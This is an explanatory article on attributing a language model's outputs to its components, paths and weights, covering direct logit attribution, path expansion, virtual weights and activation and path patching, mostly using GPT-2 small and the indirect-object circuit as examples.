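# Attributing a language model's outputs to its components, paths and weights

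## What it means to attribute an output to a part of a model

In language model research, attribution means assigning credit for an output to the parts of the network that produced it. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the credit might go to a whole layer, a single neuron or some of the numbers in a weight matrix. Attribution is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) calls attribution an open problem and argues that existing methods either need too much compute or have trouble finding the computations that matter causally.

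Two networks can behave alike but compute differently, so observing inputs and outputs is not enough to show which parts of a model produced an output. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. Two of the networks reached 99 and 97 percent accuracy on the same task. A single attention head (a kind of component explained below) was enough to carry the answer in one of them, while the smallest sufficient set in the other had five heads.

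### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes GPT-2 small as the model most often examined in studies that break this computation into parts. OpenAI released it in February 2019, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). GPT-2 small is a transformer, and much later attribution work builds on the account of that architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

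An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, in GPT-2 small a list of 768 numbers. This vector opens the residual stream at that token's position. Each of the twelve layers then adds to the stream twice, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP block. After the last layer an unembedding matrix multiplies the stream and gives the logits. The stream does no processing of its own. At the end it is simply a running total:

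final stream = embeddings + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

A normalisation step rescales the residual stream before each component reads it and again before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues mostly set this complication aside.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another, and four matrices define it. The query matrix computes a vector at the current position i, and the key matrix computes one at that position and at every earlier one. A softmax over the dot products of the query with the keys gives the attention pattern, a set of weights A_ij that sum to one and determine how much position i takes from each position j. The value matrix computes the vector that the head takes from position j, v_j = W_V x_j, where x_j is the stream at that position. The head forms the weighted average r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and the output matrix W_O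 maps it back into the stream. Queries and keys thus determine where the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. The heads in a layer work in parallel and each adds its own vector to the stream, so a researcher can consider them one by one.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. A first matrix multiplies the stream, a nonlinear function turns each resulting number into the activation of one neuron, and a second matrix maps the activations back. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, describes this computation neuron by neuron. Each neuron reads the stream with one row of the first matrix and writes to it along one column of the second. Its output is its activation times that column. Because of the nonlinear function, Elhage and colleagues could not multiply their matrices straight through an MLP block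 as they did through attention.

### Components, edges, paths and weights

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the model computes while it runs, so it changes with the input. A parameter, or weight, is a number that training has fixed. A component, in the sense used from here on, is an attention head or an MLP block. (Usage varies between authors: Oskin counts single neurons as components.)

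An edge is the direct connection by which one component's output enters another component's input. Every component reads the running total, so it receives the output of every earlier component. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that drawing the network with these edges is a choice. The software that runs the model passes one summed vector from layer to layer, with no separate connection between, for example, layer 2 and layer 9. A path is a route of one or more edges from an input or a component to the output.

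| Unit of credit | Number in GPT-2 small | How to count |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 156 | 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 12 blocks of 3,072 |
| Edges | 32,491 | query, key and value inputs separate, token positions together |
| Paths | about 10^17 | 26^12, one choice of 26 per layer |
| Weights | about 124 million | embeddings included |

An earlier component connects to a head by three edges, because the head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts the edges on this basis. Twelve layers form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each pair of layers contains 12 × 12 pairs of heads with three edges each, which gives 66 × 144 × 3 = 28,512 edges between heads. Another 3,744 join a head to an MLP block or to the embedded input, 78 run among the MLP blocks and the input, and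 157 lead to the output. Conmy and colleagues round the total to 32,000.

The number of edges depends on what counts as a node. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats each component at each token position as a separate node, which gives GPT-2 small close to 590,000 edges on short sentences. Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, has more than 25 million on the same sentences. These counts include every possible connection, and the model may make little use of most of them. A statistical test in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) picked out 1,051 of the 28,512 edges between heads.

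A model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer has too many paths to test one at a time. At each layer, a path can skip the attention or go through one of the 12 heads, and then skip the MLP block or go through it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26^12, or roughly 10^17, paths. If we also distinguish whether a path enters a head through its query, key or value, there are 74 options per layer and about 3 × 10^22 paths.

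The weights are easier to count. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) counts 7,087,872 parameters in each layer, so the twelve layers hold about 85 million. Nearly all the remaining 39 million are in the embeddings. The configuration in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives a smaller total of 84,934,656 for the same architecture, which is exactly the number of entries in the matrices of the heads and MLP blocks, without embeddings, biases or normalisation. Each head has 196,608 of these entries and each MLP block has about 4.7 million.

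A finding about a head's activation does not establish a claim about its weights, because an activation depends on both the weights and the input. A neuron may activate strongly and push the output toward "Rome" on one prompt, then add almost nothing on the next, even though its write column has not changed. Finding that a head mattered on some prompt also doesn't show which of its 196,608 weights mattered. These might be in the query and key matrices, which set the attention pattern, or in the value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies. The model uses the same weights at every position of every prompt, so changing a weight changes it for all inputs, including those no one examined. Arora and colleagues therefore treat attribution to activations and attribution to weights as two tasks, with different experiments for each.

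### The quantity to explain

Asking why a model output "Rome" is too vague for an experiment, because the model's internals respond at once to the prompt's language, the landmark it mentions and its request for a location. Researchers therefore compare two prompts that differ in only one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that the choice of second prompt affects which parts of the model the comparison identifies. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre identifies the parts that handle the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian identifies the parts that register the language. The comparison leaves out whatever the two prompts share, so it can miss a part that is essential to both answers.

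Comparing the pair also requires a number. Most studies use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. The standard example is the indirect-object task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". Hanna and colleagues measured logit(Mary) − logit(John) in GPT-2 small on a thousand such sentences and found an average of 3.80. When they changed the second "John" to a third name, which removes the clue, the average fell to 0.03. Because softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of 3.80 makes "Mary" about 45 times as probable as "John", while 0.03 makes them nearly equally probable. The aim of attribution here is to explain the gap of 3.77 between the two averages.

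Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to a probability because the difference is, up to the final normalisation, a linear function of the residual stream. Each vector that a component adds to the stream therefore adds a definite amount to the difference. By contrast, the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that promotes names over other words. However, the difference grows both when the right answer's logit rises and when the wrong answer's logit falls, so an intervention that damages the model can lower the logit of a confident wrong answer and look like an improvement. For this reason, they advise checking the two logits separately.

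### Contribution and causal effect

Attributing an output to a part of a model can mean measuring the part's contribution or its causal effect, which are easy to confuse. The contribution is what the part added to the output in the computation as it ran. The causal effect is how the output would change if the part were different or absent.

Contributions come from arithmetic. The final stream is a sum, and the logit difference is a linear reading of it once the scale of the normalisation is given, so one can take each component's vector and compute its share. Causal effects need an experiment, at least in thought. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the idea to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which one event depends on another if it would not have happened without it. They write the effect of an internal quantity z on an output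 measure m, for a given input x, as

effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where z₁ is the value that z takes in the normal run and do(z = z₂) means that the experimenter forces it to another value. That other value may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from the contrasting prompt. Each choice poses a slightly different question, and an effect has no definite size until someone has made it.

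A component's direct contribution to an output can differ from its causal effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the logit difference is 4 and a late head L directly contributes 2 of it. An early head E contributes nothing directly, but L uses E's output to find the right word, and without E, L would contribute 0. Removing either head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2, so each has a causal effect of 2. A table of direct contributions would not show E's role, while adding the two causal effects would count the same 2 logits twice.

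Removing a component can also have a smaller effect than its contribution would suggest. If a third head writes an extra 1.5 whenever L's output is missing, L still contributes 2 in the normal run, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.5. *Interpretability in the Wild* found heads in GPT-2 small that compensate in this way when other heads lose their function.

Oskin examined both questions in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, taking single neurons and single channels of attention heads as the units. Fifty-three units accounted for 90 percent of a prediction, measured by contribution. Removing thirteen changed the prediction. Eight were enough to produce the same token when every other unit at that position was set to zero. None of these counts is the single number of units behind the prediction, because each measures something different.

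Neither measure is more correct in general. A contribution describes the actual run, but it covers only what a part wrote, not why the part wrote it. A causal effect includes the indirect routes, but it describes an altered run, and the alteration may put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Some papers use these terms differently. *AtP* (2024), for example, defines a node's "contribution" as the average size of the change when its value from another prompt replaces the original, which is a causal effect in the terms used above.

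### Coarse parts and fine parts

The remaining choice is granularity, the size of the parts that receive credit. Conmy and colleagues list it as a step the researcher takes before running any experiments, and the data do not determine it.

Dividing a model into coarse parts keeps the number of experiments small. If each intervention takes one forward pass, a researcher can test all 156 components of GPT-2 small on a prompt pair in 156 runs and draw the result on a page. Testing every neuron would take 36,864 runs, and testing every weight would take 124 million. But an MLP block with 3,072 neurons can hold many functions, and an intervention on the whole block disturbs them all at once. It may show that the block matters for the indirect-object task without showing whether the block does anything specific to that task. Smaller parts should separate these functions, but they require more experiments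 and give results that are harder to summarise, because a behaviour may use different small parts on different prompts.

Li and Subramani (2026) conclude in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that both difficulties are real. They looked for circuits, small sets of parts responsible for a behaviour, in five models with 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. They argue that circuits of components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, and that circuits of neurons are too fine to characterise the task in general.

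Even a small part of a model may have more than one function. Mueller and colleagues note that the concepts people can recognise often correspond to directions in activation space that combine many neurons, in which case even a single neuron mixes functions. Some researchers have therefore replaced the model's existing parts with new ones, either features learned from activations or subcomponents cut from the weight matrices. The features come from a second model, whose errors then enter the attribution.

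## Exact decompositions of the output

The calculation of each component's contribution is exact for the last step, from the final residual stream to the logits. Keeping it exact gets harder as one works back through the layers toward the input tokens.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution computes how much each component's vector adds to the logit of a chosen token. In the form used by Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, the score of a component for token t is

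score = c · d, where d = (g / σ) ⊙ (u_t − ū)

Here c is the vector the component wrote at the last position, with its own mean subtracted. u_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and ū is the average row over the vocabulary. The final normalisation uses a learned vector of gains, g, and the standard deviation σ of the complete final stream. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. For a logit difference, the row of the wrong answer replaces ū. A head that scores 1.5 on the indirect-object task has then added 1.5 to logit(Mary) − logit(John).

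Subtracting ū removes whatever a component adds equally to all logits, which has no effect on the softmax output. Leaving it in can make an attribution unreliable. GPT-2's raw logit for the predicted token is around −100. Chen and colleagues attributed this logit using AttnLRP, an existing method that passes credit back to the input tokens. The resulting token ranking passed a deletion test on 6 percent of sentences, compared with 99 percent when they used the centred logit.

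Every component's score is divided by the same σ, but σ depends on all the components together. The scores therefore describe the run that took place exactly, but only approximately predict what would happen without one of the components. Suppose two components have scores of 3 and 1 when σ is 2. Removing the second might shrink the stream enough to lower σ to 1.5, which would raise the first component's score from 3 to 4. The total would stay at 4, even though the removed component had contributed a quarter of it.

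Direct logit attribution also leaves out what later layers do with a component's output. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, sets normalisation aside and writes the logits as W_U a + W_U R(a), where a is one head's output, W_U is the unembedding matrix and R is the computation that follows. The attribution score includes only the first term, W_U a.

Later components may also erase what earlier ones wrote. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose write direction is nearly the negative of their read direction, and suggested that some components erase information to free up space in the residual stream. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* identifies components in a trained model that write information and others that remove it, and uses them to choose prompts on which the scores are misleading. If an early head adds 2 to the logit of "Rome" and a later head removes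 the same vector, the heads get scores of 2 and −2, although their combined contribution is zero.

### Path expansion

Direct logit attribution starts from the vectors that components wrote and does not explain where those vectors came from. Elhage and colleagues went further back in small transformers that have attention heads but no MLP blocks, biases or normalisation. With one layer of heads, such a model is a product of three terms:

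T = W_U · (I + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · W_E

W_E is the embedding matrix and W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^h combines the value and output matrices of head h. The sign ⊗ joins two operations on different things: A^h, the attention pattern, mixes token positions, while W_OV^h transforms the vector at each position. The I stands for the residual stream, which carries the embedding past the heads unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum with one term for each path from the input to the logits:

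T = W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The direct path, W_U W_E, can use only the current token, so it can learn at most which tokens tend to follow which others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to one head and contains the matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E, called the head's OV circuit. This matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to another. A second matrix of the same size, the QK circuit W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E, gives the attention score between any two tokens before the softmax.

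Together the two circuits turn the head's weights into a table of three-token patterns: an earlier source token, the current token, and the next token whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues read many such patterns directly from the weights. Most were a crude form of copying, in which a head attends to an earlier token and raises that token's logit. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads by a summary measure based on eigenvalues.

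They also found errors that follow from the algebra. The QK circuit involves the source and current tokens, and the OV circuit involves the source and next tokens, but no part of the head involves all three. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

The tables are too large for anyone to take in. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV circuit has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is not mysterious but is too large for anyone to hold in their head.

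### Two layers and three kinds of composition

A second layer adds another bracket to the product, and expanding it gives

T = W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E) + Σ_(h2,h1) (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E)

where the middle sum covers the heads of both layers and the last covers every pair of a second-layer and a first-layer head. With 12 heads per layer this makes 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. Each pair acts like a single extra head, with its own attention pattern A^h2 A^h1 and its own OV matrix, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Two heads that each attend to the previous token, for example, combine into one that attends two tokens back.

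A virtual head arises from V-composition, in which the later head's value matrix reads what the earlier head wrote. The later head's query or key matrix can also read it, which is called Q-composition or K-composition. These two change where the later head attends, so their effects are contained in its attention pattern A^h2 and don't appear as separate terms in the expansion of the logits. Separating them requires expanding the later head's attention scores in the same way, splitting each side of the dot product into the embedding and the outputs of the first-layer heads.

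An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", the induction head raises the logit of "B". In a two-layer model, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies information about "A" into the stream at the position of "B". The induction head, in the second layer, forms its query from the current "A" and its keys from the stream, so the key at "B" matches the query. It attends to that position and copies "B" to the output. This use of one head's output in another head's keys is called K-composition. Elhage and colleagues confirmed the behaviour on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

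One procedure measures how much the terms of each length matter by running the model several times. The first run records all attention patterns, and every later run reuses them. In the second run, each head computes its output from the embeddings alone, but the model saves that output and adds zero to the stream instead, which leaves only the direct path. The third run adds the saved outputs to the stream, which brings in the single-head terms, and another run brings in the pairs. The fall in loss from one run to the next is the marginal value of terms of that length. In the two-layer model, most of the gain came from single-head terms, mainly those of the second layer, and virtual heads had a small effect.

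The first layer still matters despite this result. The procedure holds the attention patterns at their recorded values, so an induction head attends to the right place in every run. The second layer gets all the credit for this, even though the induction head would have attended elsewhere without the previous-token head in the first layer. Elhage and colleagues state that the test applies only to V-composition.

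They also measured composition from the weights, by multiplying the matrices of an earlier and a later head and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. Because of a bug, the diagram they first published showed significant K-composition with a single first-layer head and little else. The corrected diagram shows more composition, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

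### Where exactness ends

The expansion is linear in the input tokens only while the attention patterns stay fixed. Changing a token changes the queries and keys, so the softmax distributes attention differently and the coefficients of the sum change. For a single prompt, the expansion decomposes the logits exactly, but it does not explain the attention patterns it uses.

MLP blocks cause a more serious difficulty because their neurons are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, and two earlier components send it 3 and −2. Its activation is 1. Separately, the inputs would produce 3 and 0, which do not add up to 1, and algebra does not determine how to divide the 1 between them. The expansion still works on either side of the nonlinear function. A neuron's input is an exact sum over earlier components, and a last-layer neuron's effect on the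 logits is its activation times a fixed vector, apart from the final normalisation. But MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and most paths in a deep model go through several of them.

### Large weights that do not matter

The products of matrices in a path expansion are examples of virtual weights. If one layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix W_out and a later layer reads from it through W_in, the product W_in W_out gives the strength of every connection between them, however many layers separate them. Virtual weights do not depend on the prompt, so they seem to describe the whole model at once. The obvious way to use them is to look for the largest ones.

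In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested whether large virtual weights are the important ones. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, so that the matrix products are exact. They replaced the MLP block with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the block's output from features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and kept its error as a separate term. Writing out every connection among tokens, positions, features and logits gave 331 million virtual weights. A model with 2.9 million parameters cannot set that many values independently, so some must be side effects of others.

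One of these side effects appears when the model is completing ACETYLCHOLINE and the latest token is "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The correct continuation, "E", has a smaller weight. None of the three main paths (direct, attention and MLP) ranks "E" first, but all three score it fairly high, and its total score is the highest.

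Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the output probabilities. For a weight w that runs from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where p_j is the probability the model gives to token j and E is the average over text. A weight can be large and have almost no effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. Take a weight of 3 toward a token with a probability of 0.0001, and a weight of 0.5 toward a token with a probability of 0.5, both with s = 1. The first has an effectiveness of about 0.00045 and the second of about 0.031, roughly seventy times as much.

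Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a positive value means that the weight improves the predictions. The connection from "IN" to "utions" can only be harmful, because whenever it has an effect, it takes probability away from the token that actually comes next. The harm is small, since the connection's effectiveness was about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

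Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Large weights are not always misleading, though, since the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text pointed to sensible continuations.

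Reading one family of weights at a time can also mislead. One feature activates on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights from the input come from token positions. Position also affects the feature through attention, and Turner and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. The negative weights from other whitespace tokens explained more of the feature's behaviour, because they keep it inactive where the surrounding code would otherwise activate it.

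Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), from about 3.4. However, keeping just 1 percent, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, badly hurt performance. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Even a tiny model is left with tens of millions of connections to interpret, and Turner and colleagues suspect that this is due more to the choice of tokens and features as endpoints than to the filtering method. Although the size of a virtual weight can be computed from the parameters alone, measuring its importance also requires data, and they estimated effectiveness over about 537 million tokens.

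### Passing credit back through a deep model

UNPACK, the method of Chen and colleagues, works on single prompts and extends the decomposition to deep models with MLP blocks. It treats both attention heads and MLP blocks as weighted sums of values. A head uses its attention weights to sum the vectors it takes from each position, and an MLP block uses its neurons' activations to sum their write columns. UNPACK keeps all these routing weights as they were in the forward pass, starts from the direct logit attribution scores, and passes the credit backward by repeating two steps until it reaches the embeddings.

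The first step divides a component's credit among its values, according to how much each weighted value contributed in the relevant direction. The second step passes each share to the earlier components responsible for it. For an MLP neuron these are the components that wrote its input. For a head there are three branches, and each gets a third of the credit:

- The key branch goes to components that wrote at the attended position, in proportion to their part in the attention score.
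- The query branch goes to components that wrote at the current position, also by their part in that score.
- The value branch goes to components that wrote at the attended position, by their part in the vector that the head took from there.

The equal thirds are a convention. UNPACK's rule for neurons is also a convention, and it makes the attribution inexact, unlike path expansion. For the neuron with inputs 3 and −2, a strictly proportional rule divides each input by their sum, 1, so one component would get three times the neuron's credit and the other minus two times. Multiplied over many layers, such factors grow without limit. UNPACK therefore keeps the divisor at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute inputs, here 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the two shares become 0.75 and −0.5. They no longer add up to 1, so some credit is lost. In a small test on 15 prompts, the attribution without this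 floor ranked input tokens correctly about as often as chance. Any multiplier from 0.2 upward worked.

Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK's connection strengths with the effects of ablation, the removal of a component's output, in five models from the open Pythia family with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each chosen component, they subtracted its vector from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP blocks, and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between connection strength and the rise in perplexity was 0.72 to 0.86 for connections to attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for connections to MLP blocks. These correlations are strong, but they test only the connection strengths, which come directly from the linear sums before any credit is passed back. They therefore do not support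 the equal thirds or the floor.

A better test of the backward steps is whether they find known routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* had established connections among heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by path patching, which replaces the signal on one connection with its value from a contrasting prompt. In that account, some heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads steer the name mover heads away from it, and the name mover heads copy a name to the output. Chen and colleagues started UNPACK at the receiving heads on 100 prompts and ranked all earlier heads except those in the first layer (layer 0).

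| Known connection | Branch | Median rank | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | key | 3 | 98% |

The branch was also correct, since the S-inhibition heads ranked lower on the key side of the name movers, with a median rank of 10, and appeared there in 48 percent of cases. When Chen and colleagues added up the credit that reached each input word, the second mention of the repeated name got 7.3 percent of the positive credit for predicting that name, and the first mention got 22.2 percent. This fits the second mention triggering the suppression.

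Chen and colleagues had to leave layer 0 out of the ranking because its components get high credit on every prompt. They compared the task with control prompts in which no name repeats. One S-inhibition head supplied 1.46 percent of the credit flowing into the name movers on the task and 0.60 percent on the controls, while a layer-0 head supplied 13.1 percent and 16.7 percent. They conclude that layer-0 components behave like a constant the model adds on every prompt, which contributes to the output but does not explain why the model chose a particular name.

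Only the control prompts revealed this. Chen and colleagues had no matched control for another task, in which GPT-2 must complete a range of years with a later year. The groups of components identified by earlier research ranked between about fourth and tenth when layer 0 was included, and in the top four when it was excluded. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have had no reason in that task to exclude layer 0.

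### Counting the parts behind one prediction

Even exact contributions can give very different counts of the parts that matter. Oskin wrote the logit of the predicted token as a sum over 46,080 units, made up of 36,864 neurons and 9,216 channels of attention heads. For each of 115 predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, he ranked the units from most positive to most negative contribution and counted how many it took to reach 90 percent of the total. The median count depended on how the total was defined.

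| Total used as the denominator | Units needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|
| Net: positive minus negative contributions | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute values of all contributions | 23,971 |

The gap is so wide because the contributions mostly cancel. In this model, the negative contributions had a median total magnitude of 20 times the net sum. If the net sum is 1, the negative contributions total −20 and the positive ones 21. If you add units from the top of the ranking, the running sum reaches 0.9 after 53 units, all of them positive. The remaining positive units would raise it to 21 before the negative ones brought it back down to 1.

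Dividing by the net therefore assumes that the remaining positive contributions and all the negative ones offset each other, and that neither belongs in an explanation of the prediction. The arithmetic cannot justify this, because many other sets of units would also sum to 0.9. Choosing the largest positive ones is a decision about what to count as the cause. The choice of unit also affects the result. When Oskin counted whole heads instead of channels, the count fell from 53 to 24.

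Oskin argues that the cancelling mass is overhead from carrying information between layers in a crowded stream. He fitted a fixed linear map to each layer and found that it accounted for 74 percent of what a typical layer adds to the stream, whatever the model was about to predict. He also looked for units that suppress a specific rival token and found none. But the overhead is not entirely separate from the answer, since the fixed maps alone produced the right token on a quarter of the predictions. Keeping only a prediction's circuit at its position, 57 units in that test, also reduced the token's lead over its nearest rival by 10.84 logits, compared with 36.18 for a random set of the same size. A set that accounts for nearly all of a logit in the decomposition evidently cannot produce it alone, because its units need inputs from the parts that were removed.

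Oskin's other two counts come from changing the model. To find how many units a prediction could not lose, he removed the top-ranked units in order until the predicted token changed. The median was 13 units among the predictions where this worked. Removing the same number of random units changed the token at most 5 percent of the time. The logit fell by only about half the removed contributions because the remaining units partly compensated.

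To find the eight units that were enough to produce the token, Oskin ran a search that kept every unit outside the chosen set at zero. The search started from the set whose removal had changed the token, added units that supplied inputs to its members until the token reappeared, and then removed every unit it could without losing the token. He excluded the 12 percent of predictions for which the token embedding alone gave the right answer, and eight is the median over the rest. Eight random units never produced the token, and the eight largest contributors did so on only 7 percent of predictions, so ranking units by contribution would not have found these sets.

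The eight units are not unique either. Starting the search from random units produced sets of similar size, and in about a fifth of the cases where both searches succeeded, the two sets shared no units. The model ran normally at all other positions, so the attention channels among the eight could still use everything the full model had computed for the earlier words.

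## Interventions on components and on paths

The decompositions above give contributions, but measuring causal effects requires intervening on the model. Activation patching changes everything a component writes, while path patching changes only what one component passes to another.

### Activation patching

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe activation patching as three forward passes:

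1. Run the model on the original prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output measure.
2. Run it on the contrasting prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and store every component's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but replace one component's output with the stored value. The model recomputes everything after that point from the altered stream.

The effect is the output measure in the first run minus its value in the third. The first two runs are the same for every component, so testing all 156 components in GPT-2 small takes 158 forward passes.

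This direction, from the contrasting prompt into the original, is called noising. Denoising puts a value from the original prompt into a run on the contrasting one and measures how much of the original answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show that the two can disagree. In it, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". The contrasting prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head does not, because the neuron still receives input from a random word where "Peace" should be. Noising therefore finds parts that are necessary for the answer, while denoising finds parts that are sufficient to restore it. Denoising favors late components because their stored values already reflect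 the model's earlier computation.

### Path patching

When a researcher patches a component, the change reaches every later component that reads the stream. Path patching restricts it to one sender and one receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final stream. The procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* has four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every head's output.
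2. Run it on the original prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output replaced by its value from the first run, and every other head's output held at its value from the second. Store the query, key or value that the receiver would compute from this stream.
4. Run it on the original prompt, replacing only the receiver's query, key or value with the one just stored. Recompute everything after it and read the logit difference.

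Holding the other heads fixed in the third run keeps the change from reaching the receiver through them. In the fourth run, the change can spread from the receiver to the output by every route. The result is therefore the sender's influence on the output through that receiver.

The first two runs can be reused for every sender, and each sender then needs two more. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one receiver takes at most 290 runs per prompt pair. If the receiver is the final stream, the third run gives the logits, so the fourth is unnecessary. Testing all 28,512 edges between heads separately would take at least one run per edge.

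Some methods called path patching do not isolate an edge. The procedure above recomputes the MLP blocks in the third run, so a "direct" path between two heads may pass through MLP blocks. A variant in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) holds no other components fixed. It measures how much of the sender's effect goes through the receiver by any route, so it cannot establish that the two heads communicate directly.

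### A component whose effects partly cancel

Suppose component A writes 2, and component B reads that value and writes minus half of it, −1. The output is their sum, 1. On the contrasting prompt, all three values are 0.

| Replaced with its value on the contrasting prompt | A's part of the output | B's part of the output | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −1 | 1 | |
| A, everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
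| A's direct edge to the output | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| The edge from A to B | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Activation patching gives A a score of 1, because A raises the output by 2 directly and lowers it by 1 through B. A would also score 1 in a network where A had no direct edge to the output and B passed on half of its input. Patching A's direct edge distinguishes the two networks, because the effect is 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

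Adding the scores of A and B gives 1 + (−1) = 0, although the output differs by 1 between the two prompts. The sum counts B's −1 twice, once as part of A's total effect and once as B's own. Adding the effects of the two edges that enter the output gives 2 + (−1) = 1, which counts each route once. The effects of the two edges that leave A also add up to A's total effect, but adding the effects of all three edges counts the route through B twice. These sums work only because the example is linear, and in a real model separate effects often don't add up to the total effect.

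### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced this form of path patching to trace the indirect-object task through GPT-2 small. The researchers filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The contrasting prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. The researchers worked backward from the logits and averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

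They first patched the path from each head to the logits. Patching this path for three late heads, called name movers, greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. To check from the weights that the heads copy names, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens over 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Patching two other heads, called negative name movers, raised the logit difference. These heads also attend to names but lower the names' logits.

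The researchers next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched paths into the name movers' queries and identified four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They set aside the name movers' values and keys without testing them, because the values seemed simply to copy names and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much about the task.

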